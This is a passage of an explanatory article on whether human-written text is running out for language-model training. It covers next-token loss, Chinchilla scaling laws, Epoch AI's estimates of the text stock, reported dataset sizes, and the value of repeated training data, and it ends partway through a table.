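# The limits of human-written training text and the search for new machine experience

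## What do language models learn from?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and people use those predictions to answer questions, write code and hold conversations. The early models learned almost entirely from human-written text, such as web pages, books, encyclopedias and academic papers. The supply of such text is finite and grows slowly. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of good text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) states that model builders have already used almost the entire internet.

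Developers can stretch a limited supply of human-written text by repeating or rewriting it. They can also look for training material that machines produce themselves, for instance by playing games against themselves or attempting problems whose answers a program can check. Knowing what ordinary training does with a sentence, and why it needs so many, helps show what this material would have to replace.

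### One sentence through pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with a sentence that begins "So long and thanks for all the". Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, but the figure varies with the tokenizer and the text. The dataset used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) held 16.2 billion words in 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 of a word per token. Tokenizers often cut words in other languages into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

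A language model is a long calculation whose result depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Given the tokens of "So long and thanks for", a model calculates a probability for each token it could produce next. In the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

The actual next word is "all". The loss at this position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given "all" a probability of only 0.08, the loss would have been 2.53, and at a probability of 1 it would have been zero. At the next position, the model receives the sentence up to and including "all" and gives the correct word, "the", a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26. The training program averages these losses over a large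 batch of text.

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. During pretraining, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the average loss, and how steeply. The training program then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which generally raises the probability the model gives to the correct next word. Pretraining repeats this procedure over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is always the right answer.

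The model's guesses don't affect the text it receives during training. If it favored "the" after "thanks for", the training program would still feed it the real sentence, where the next word is "all". This practice is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin).

Predicting the next word well requires knowledge. To complete "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic, and to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it needs a fact about literature. Models also learn any biases in the text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model that has seen "he" often enough after "The professor said that" may come to associate professors with men.

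### How loss depends on size and data

Training a large model is expensive, so researchers train many small ones, fit a formula to the results and use it to forecast the loss of a larger run. Such a formula is a scaling law. The standard one comes from the company DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens:

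L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are fitted constants.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text such as "So long and thanks for" has several reasonable endings. A/N^α is the loss from using a model too small to hold all the patterns in the language, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the loss from training on too little text, and it shrinks as D grows. As Lovelace and colleagues point out, the formula assumes that every token is new to the model, so it does not cover repeated text.

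The constants first published were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed most of the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding in the printed values had added to the error. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. We can use these values to compare two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, that used about the same computing power in different ways.

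| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Even a difference of 0.03 can matter. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, beat it across a large range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla's average accuracy was 67.5%, more than 7% above Gopher's.

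Because the exponents are small, the loss falls slowly as text and parameters are added. Halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as much text, and halving the size term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters. A larger model also cannot fully make up for missing text. If D stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula puts the loss of even an infinitely large model at 1.89, which is the floor plus 0.075 from the data term. More text would reduce that 0.075, but more computers alone would not.

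### How much text a given amount of compute requires

Compute, in this context, is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it by counting. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, which gives 2N operations. Working backward through the calculation to find the corrections costs about twice as much, another 4N. Over D tokens the total is

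C ≈ 6ND

For Chinchilla this comes to 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

With a fixed budget C, a larger model must therefore be trained on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where 1% more parameters and 1% more text would reduce it equally, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, both sides are about 0.028. For Gopher, 1% more text would have helped nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters, so DeepMind had built it too large for its data.

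Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has become the usual rule of thumb. If D = 20N, the compute rule becomes C ≈ 120N², so compute grows with the square of model size. Four times Chinchilla's compute would therefore train a model twice as large on twice as much text, or 140 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens. A hundred times its compute would require ten times its text, or 14 trillion tokens.

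The doubling does not depend on the number 20. Hoffmann and colleagues solved the general trade-off and found that the best amount of data, D, grows as compute, C, raised to the power α/(α+β). When α and β are equal, that is the square root of C, and fourfold compute means exactly twice the data. With the corrected constants, the factor is 1.97. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier put the exponent at 0.27, so that fourfold compute needed only 1.45 times the text and most of the extra compute should go into bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far parameters move at each step. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for all their runs, whatever their length, and this made training on less data look worse than it was.

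The ratio of 20 is less settled at today's scale. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds, both in Chinchilla's results and in a separate set of training runs called Farseer, that model size and data should each grow as the square root of compute, which would keep the ratio constant. *Skaling* (2026), also using the Farseer runs, finds that the best ratio falls as compute rises, to between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter at 2 × 10^25 operations. The standard formula, fitted to the same runs, gives about 380. Both estimates are extrapolations, because 2 × 10^25 operations is an order of magnitude beyond the data. If the ratio does fall, the need for text grows more slowly than the doubling rule implies.

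Builders also depart from the rule on purpose, because it minimizes the loss for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model afterward. Jurafsky and Martin explain that large models are expensive to run, so builders often train a smaller one for longer on more text. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, about 37 per parameter. The demand for text can therefore be well above what the rule suggests.

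### After pretraining

A pretrained model continues text, which is not always what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and produced "The small dog crossed the road," which is a plausible continuation but useless as a translation.

Instruction tuning corrects this by imitation. Builders collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a suitable response, and train the model to predict the tokens of the response in the same way as in pretraining. A stage of human feedback usually follows, in which people compare two responses to the same request and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Builders then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. (Human feedback often relies on reinforcement learning too, with people's preferences in place of the checking program.)

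One of the textbook's sample problems can introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Herman feeds the birds half a cup of seed in the morning and half a cup in the afternoon, every day in December, January and February. How many cups does he need? The answer is 90.

The *environment* is the setting in which the learner acts. Here it is little more than the question and a small program that checks whether the final number is 90. The *policy* is how the learner chooses what to do. For a language model, it consists of the probabilities assigned to the next token, so any change in the parameters changes the policy. An *attempt* is a complete run from the question to a final answer, including the working. The *reward* is the attempt's score, which is 1 if the final number is 90 and 0 otherwise.

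Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Two end in the correct answer, 90, and several of the others leave out the afternoon feeding and end in 45. The training program raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the six failures. This signal is much coarser than the one in pretraining, where every position came with a right answer, because a single score covers the whole attempt and doesn't show which step went wrong. But nobody had to write out a solution. After the update, the model tries again, and perhaps four of the eight attempts succeed.

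An environment can include much more than a question and a checker. If the model may use a calculator, the calculator is part of the environment, and the number it returns becomes part of the information available to the model. In chess, the environment includes the opponent. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt its policy.

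### A fixed record and experience

The second round of eight attempts did not exist when training began. The model produced it, and a weaker or stronger model would have produced something else. Pretraining text, by contrast, is complete before training starts. The model is given the same words, "So long and thanks for all the", whether its predictions are hopeless or excellent, because teacher forcing supplies the original text at every word instead of the model's own predictions.

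Experience is data that a system produces by acting in an environment and observing what follows. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that future systems will learn mostly from experience and will surpass human abilities by doing so. Unlike a written record, experience can change as the learner improves. Once all eight attempts at the birdseed problem succeed, there is no reason to prefer one over another, so the model can learn nothing more from that problem. By then, however, it may sometimes solve a harder problem that it used to fail every time, and it can start to learn from that one.

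Training data can be fixed whether a person or a model wrote it. If someone saves a million model-written solutions to a file and trains another model on them, the file stays the same as that model learns, just as a collection of human writing would. Human feedback falls somewhere between fixed data and a model's own experience, because people judge responses that a model wrote, but they may have compared responses from an earlier version that made different mistakes.

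When a model learns from experience through reinforcement learning, it can be rewarded only for what it tries, whereas a book can describe a method it would never have tried.

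## How much human text is there, and how much has been used?

The most detailed estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They forecast that if trends continued, language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

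### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every page on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words, some common and some rare, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. They then compared those counts with the share of pages containing each word in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in the collection and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

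An average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

When the team used ranges instead of single values, the median was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the page count. Google's result counts are rough, and the team used the ones Google supplies to programs, which are about twice as high as those on its website.

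Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive and the source of most open training datasets, holds about 130 trillion tokens. For an upper bound, the team used the user statistics of large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up the uploads from each year gives about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including text behind logins that search engines can't reach.

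### From raw text to usable text

A lot of web text either doesn't improve a model or makes it worse. There is no accepted measure of quality, so Villalobos and colleagues considered one dataset better than another if the same amount of it produces a better model. They relied on two filtering experiments. In one, filters removed about 30% of the web text, and models trained on the rest outperformed those trained on curated collections. In the other, the best model came from keeping only a tenth of the original text. They concluded that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting performance much. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 20%, which leaves about 100 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens.

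The other adjustment raises the total, because a model can learn something from a second or third pass through the same text. The team estimated that repetition makes the stock worth two to five times as much. Taking the middle of that range as well, about 3.2, turns 100 trillion into 320 trillion, close to the published figure. So the 300 trillion tokens are about 100 trillion tokens of different text, each read about three times.

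Epoch AI's first forecast was much more pessimistic. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026, though the 2024 study reports the predicted date as 2024. They assumed that good training data was about half scraped web pages and half books, papers and other curated collections, which limited their estimate of the supply to about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections. This raised the estimate fivefold, and the evidence on repeating training data raised it further.

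The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, still puts the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion (10^13) tokens and describes models as already approaching that limit. It cites the 2024 study but does not show how the figure was calculated. The figure most likely carries over the estimate that Epoch AI had abandoned, since the two are equal.

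### When demand catches up

To forecast when developers would run out of human text, Villalobos and colleagues also had to project how much they would want. The training datasets of notable language models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2010, and the largest in 2024 typically held about 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, demand would grow from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, reaching that level in 2028.

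A second projection started from computing power. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute rule C ≈ 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6)

This projection follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows, because electricity, chips and money limit how fast compute can grow. The team gave the two projections equal weight. The median date for full use was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

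The supply of web text is growing much more slowly than the compute used for pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. At those rates, text increases by 16% over five years and compute by a factor of about 1,000. Using that much more compute at a constant 20 tokens per parameter requires about 32 times as much text.

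If a builder did use all 300 trillion tokens, the rule would allow a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take

6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion = 2.7 × 10^28 operations

Epoch AI's own figure is 5 × 10^28 operations, because it projects a stock of about 400 trillion tokens when demand catches up. That much text supports 20 trillion parameters and 4.8 × 10^28 operations. Current models are well short of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, less than a fifth of 15 trillion. The gap in compute is much wider, because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Pro model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion for each token. By the same formula, training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10^25 operations, almost 3,000 times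 fewer than the full stock would support.

Training small models on extra text, which Villalobos and colleagues call overtraining, would use up the stock of text sooner. A model overtrained by a factor of five is trained on 100 tokens per parameter, which takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same training compute. That is about one year's growth in demand, so the date moves from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and would have used up the stock by 2025. Meta overtrained its Llama 3 70B by a factor of about ten.

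### What builders report using

Since the forecast, several companies have published the size of their training data. The table uses figures from *Kimi K2* (2025), *Motif 3* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4*, and Microsoft AI's report (2026) on its model MAI-Thinking-1. The figures for SmolLM3 and Olmo, two open models, come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

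| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | over 15 trillion |
| Olmo 7B | 2025 | 6.1 trillion |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11.2 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

Two other 2025 models were trained on more tokens. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, some of them synthetic, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, including images and video. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training the base model of Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media, for a total of about 30 trillion.

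If the largest datasets had kept growing 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached 36 trillion in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. The biggest datasets of 2025 matched that projection, but DeepSeek's 33 trillion in 2026 is less than half the projected size. To use 300 trillion tokens by 2028, somebody would have to build a dataset nine times as large as DeepSeek's in about two years.

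This makes 2028 look early, but important evidence is missing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of their datasets, and they may well use more than anyone in the table. The slowdown could also have causes other than scarcity. AI companies now spend a good deal of compute on reinforcement learning, and stricter filtering shrinks a dataset even when more text is available.

### Three meanings of "used up"

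People who say that AI has run out of data may mean that developers have used all text, all the good text, or all the text that would improve a strong model.

Model builders have not used all human text, or even all the text on the public web. In their survey, van Duijn and colleagues overstate the case by claiming that model builders use almost the entire internet. According to the website Live in the Future, Microsoft's crawler collected about 1.2 trillion pages for MAI-Thinking-1, and 794 billion remained after the company removed exact duplicates, piracy sites and adult content. That is over three times Epoch AI's median estimate for Google's whole index, though still within the estimate's interval. Microsoft did not use most of this material. Half of the ordinary web text was never used to train the model, according to the software company Arize's summary of the same report.

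Whether good text has run out depends on the subject. Microsoft had only about 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, and trained its model on them more than five times. Code is easier to find. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reports 28% more unique code tokens than the previous model had, from newer copies of code-hosting sites and a wider search for web pages containing code. Better filters also find more good text in what people have already written. Zhipu trained a classifier, a program that sorts text, to pick out pages with useful facts from material that other filters had rated medium or low.

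The remaining claim is the hardest to test, but the scaling law from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much there is to gain. With the corrected constants, the part of the loss caused by limited data is 0.024 at 33 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion. Nine times as much text would therefore lower the loss by about 0.013, less than half of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. This is probably an overestimate, because the formula treats every additional token as new and as good as the rest, whereas the leftover text consists largely of what the filters rejected. The formula also extrapolates far beyond the 500 billion tokens of the original experiments. Because the loss is an average, a small change in it can hide large improvements on particular subjects. A few billion tokens about a subject that was rare in the training data might improve the model more than trillions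 of tokens from further web pages.

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever compared data to fossil fuel, said that "we've achieved peak data", and predicted the end of pretraining as we know it. But that spring, the leader of Epoch AI's study had expected that companies would not really feel the data shortage until at least the end of the decade, according to *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024).

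Laboratories still report gains from pretraining. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". Bengio and colleagues likewise find that more computing power for initial training continues to improve models. But a lower loss does not guarantee a product worth its cost. They give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

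Sutskever and the laboratories disagree less than it seems, because he was talking about the supply of human text and they are talking about the gains from pretraining, which can also rise through larger models, better filters, more code or repeated text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models alone could bring as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text. This would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would then level off.

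### What is left outside the public web

Books are the most obvious reserve. Google counted about 130 million different books in 2010. Harvard's library released a dataset in 2025 with 983,000 scanned volumes and 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 tokens per volume. At that length, 130 million books would hold about 32 trillion tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek's whole training run used. Many of these books exist only on paper, and most of the recent ones are under copyright. Old books alone supply far less text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on historical text. Its 140 billion training tokens took 2.59 passes through the data, so the dataset held about 54 billion tokens.

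In the United States, the law on training with copyrighted books is still developing. In June 2025, a federal district judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that the company could scan print books it had bought. He did not extend this to the pirated copies in its library, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. His ruling does not bind other courts. Companies can avoid this question by buying licenses. Fortune (2024) reported that technology companies were already paying for high-quality sources, and Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens include licensed material.

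Private messages are a far larger source. Villalobos and colleagues start from Meta's messaging apps, which carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Messages in a WhatsApp sample averaged 5.66 words. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 7 tokens per message, or 260 trillion tokens a year. (They get 165 trillion because they multiply by 0.8 instead of dividing.) They put the total stock in messaging apps at about 1,000 trillion tokens, and the closed parts of social media at about the same. Training on messages would, in their view, be a grave violation of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. Competing companies hold the data, so no single developer could use all of it, and much of it is small talk. They estimate that even using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly.

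Conversations with chatbots are easier to collect, since the developer already stores them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that they could be unusually valuable, because millions of users bring models difficult problems and a model can spend extra compute on its answers. The resulting text may be slightly better than what the model could otherwise produce. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That figure covers only what the models wrote, and the amount users wrote is much harder to estimate. Meta's training data for Llama 4 already included people's conversations with its AI assistant, along with their public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

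A developer could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying for bulk text makes little sense at that price, but it can be worth paying experts for small amounts of material that the web has little of, such as worked solutions to unusual technical problems.

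Images and video add less than their file sizes suggest. The team counted each image as 30 tokens, a compromise between an estimate of three and the hundreds that image models typically use, and arrived at about 300 trillion tokens for all images. They also counted each second of video as 30 tokens. YouTube receives about a trillion seconds of video a year, so ten years of uploads would be worth about 300 trillion tokens. The paper gives 100 trillion, apparently by mistake, and scales this up to 1,350 trillion for all video; the corrected total would be about 4,000 trillion. But 30 tokens per second may be far too many. If the useful part of a video is mostly what people say in it, each second is worth at most 4 or 5 tokens, and ten years of YouTube uploads about 50 trillion. Astronomy and genomics produce far more data, but most of it is repetitive or noisy, and nobody knows how much it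 would help a language model.

### Languages with little text

The amount of text available varies widely by language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by the tracking firm W3Techs that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, against nearly half for English. That share of Epoch AI's 510 trillion tokens would be 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, or about 1.3 trillion after filtering. W3Techs counts websites, not words, so the real amount could be much higher. Much Chinese writing never reaches the open web because people post it on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share their data with outside developers. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields including healthcare, finance and manufacturing. Meanwhile, Chinese publishers are adding clauses that forbid AI training.

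Tamil already has a severe shortage of training text. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model built mainly for Tamil, for which finding text took longer than training. After converting scanned and badly encoded books and removing duplicates, the builders had 39.4 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 2 billion parameters. They also had 8.8 billion tokens of translated Tamil but limited themselves to about 1.5 billion, because machine-translated material had made an earlier model worse. Tamil that people had written in the Latin alphabet, as many do online, came to only about 20 million tokens.

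### A supply that is closing and changing

Part of the web that developers used in the past is now off limits to those who respect its owners' wishes. A website can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt, though crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that feed common training datasets. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, sites used robots.txt to close off about 5% of all tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was over 28%. Separately, the sites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

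Microsoft's crawler obeys these files, according to finisky's post *MAI-Thinking-1*. Microsoft still used unlicensed pages, and The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* reports that the company is probably relying on fair use. Refusing a crawler mostly affects future text, since older copies of the same pages may already be in Common Crawl or a company's own archive.

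People now write less of some kinds of text that models have learned from. Early models learned a good deal about code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared activity there with activity on Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Questions that programmers would have posted there now go to chatbots, and only the company that runs the chatbot can learn from them.

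New web pages are also less and less likely to be written by humans. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. It found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them, and on 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In samples from early 2026, the program flagged 9.4% of pages on commercial (.com) addresses but only about 1% on .edu and .gov addresses.

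The 35% figure is uncertain. According to Pew Research Center's description of its method, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable publication date, and those pages are not a random sample of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI-written text, so it wrongly flags some human-written pages. However, a more accurate commercial detector produced similar overall shares and the same upward trend. Other counts are higher, such as a study by the firm Graphite Growth, cited in The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026), which found that AI had written as many online articles as people had.

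AI-written pages make it harder to add to the stock of human text, though they don't reduce what already exists. Training repeatedly on model output can damage a model, a problem called model collapse, so developers try to filter that output from their training data. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages for this reason, and Microsoft removes text its detectors identify as AI-written. If a third of new text comes from models and the web grows by 3% a year, the human part grows by only about 2%.

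## How far can the same text be stretched?

When new human text is scarce, developers can train on existing text more than once. They trained most early large language models for a single epoch, or one full pass through the dataset, and some researchers advised against repeating any data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested that advice with over 400 training runs, on models with up to about 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for one epoch on 178 billion tokens, and an identical model for four epochs on 44 billion of those tokens. Repetition raised the loss on unseen text by only 0.5%.

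### What repeated text is worth

To predict such results, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of training tokens in the standard scaling law with a smaller number, the effective data:

D̂ = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* a fitted constant that controls how quickly repetition loses its value. They found R* to be about 15, which makes each epoch worth about 6% less than the one before. For four epochs, R is 3, and the formula gives

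D̂ = U(1 + 15(1 − e^(−3/15))) ≈ 3.7U

Four epochs on the same text are therefore worth about as much as one epoch on 3.7 times as much fresh text. As R grows, the exponential term goes to zero and D̂ approaches 16U, so no amount of repetition could make the text worth more than 16 times its size in fresh text.

The constant R* depends on how the models are built and trained. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to their own runs and got an R* of only 4.4 for ordinary models. They raised it to 6.9 with sparse training, which keeps half the parameters at zero and regularly changes which ones.

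| Epochs | Value of the text if R* = 15 | Value if R* = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0U | 1.9U |
| 4 | 3.7U | 3.2U |
| 8 | 6.6U | 4.5U |
| 16 | 10.5U | 5.3U |
| No limit | 16U | 5.4U |

The choice of constant makes little difference up to four epochs, but at 16 it changes the answer by a factor of two. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the gain from repetition, so multiplying it by any of these values would count that gain twice.

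Muennighoff and colleagues also found that replacing up to half of the text with Python code didn't lower the model's scores on ordinary language tasks. They estimate that doubling a dataset with code and then training on it for four epochs would work about as well as having eight times as much unique data.

### When another epoch does harm

An extra epoch can make a model worse by causing it to overfit, which means learning details of its training text that don't help to predict anything else. The model's loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on unseen text rises. The effective-data formula doesn't allow for this, because it treats an extra epoch as useless at worst. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some of their runs, such as those with 44 epochs, and acknowledged that their formula did not cover it.

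Lovelace and colleagues corrected this by adding a penalty to the standard scaling law. In its simplest form, their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1+R))^β + P·R·N/U

The data term now counts every token the model processes, repeated or not. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs, R, and with the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. P is a fitted constant. Each further epoch adds the same penalty but reduces the data term by less than the previous one, so the loss eventually starts to rise, and it rises sooner for a larger model.

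The team fitted this law and more flexible versions of it to hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs. They then used three laws to choose a model size and a number of epochs for the same text and compute, and trained the models that each law recommended. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations:

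| Law used to choose | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective data and parameters (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty, four-constant version | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The top and bottom rows differ by about 0.14 in loss. The penalty law also did best in the other two settings tested.

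Its advice is the opposite of that of Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended putting extra compute mainly into more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to a shortcut in the earlier work, which took the basic constants of the scaling law from DeepMind's experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the earlier work's own single-epoch runs. Refitting them raised this to 99%, and the earlier data then also favored larger models.

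In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text more directly. They also trained the same models on fresh text, so for each repeated run they could look up how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. Heavy repetition could make a model worse. Where they could make the comparison, about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text.

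With 1 billion tokens of web text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. But when Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number stayed close to 4 at every size. So developers who scale up a model need to cut the number of epochs only if the dataset doesn't grow in proportion.

The order of the repeats matters too. Showing the model each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, far more than most other effects measured. Code could also be repeated less than prose before performance suffered, probably because code is more predictable to begin with.

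Developers often repeat only the scarce part of their data, as Microsoft did with mathematics. Chai and Xiong imitated this by drawing half of the training tokens from a small subset of web text. Compared with training on fresh text, eight passes through the subset raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte for a 45-million-parameter model and by 0.022 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Two passes raised it by at most 0.004.

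### Training that resists overfitting

All these limits depend on how developers train the model. Regularization methods make it harder for a model to memorize its training text. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each update, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it away from zero.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* describes how much regularization can help when compute is unlimited. Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, roughly as much as 800 library books. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75.

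They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay for their larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily with model size, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, does better than a single model. Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. Three of them together beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, the team attributes this to each model learning different useful patterns from the same data.

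| Method | Loss on 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
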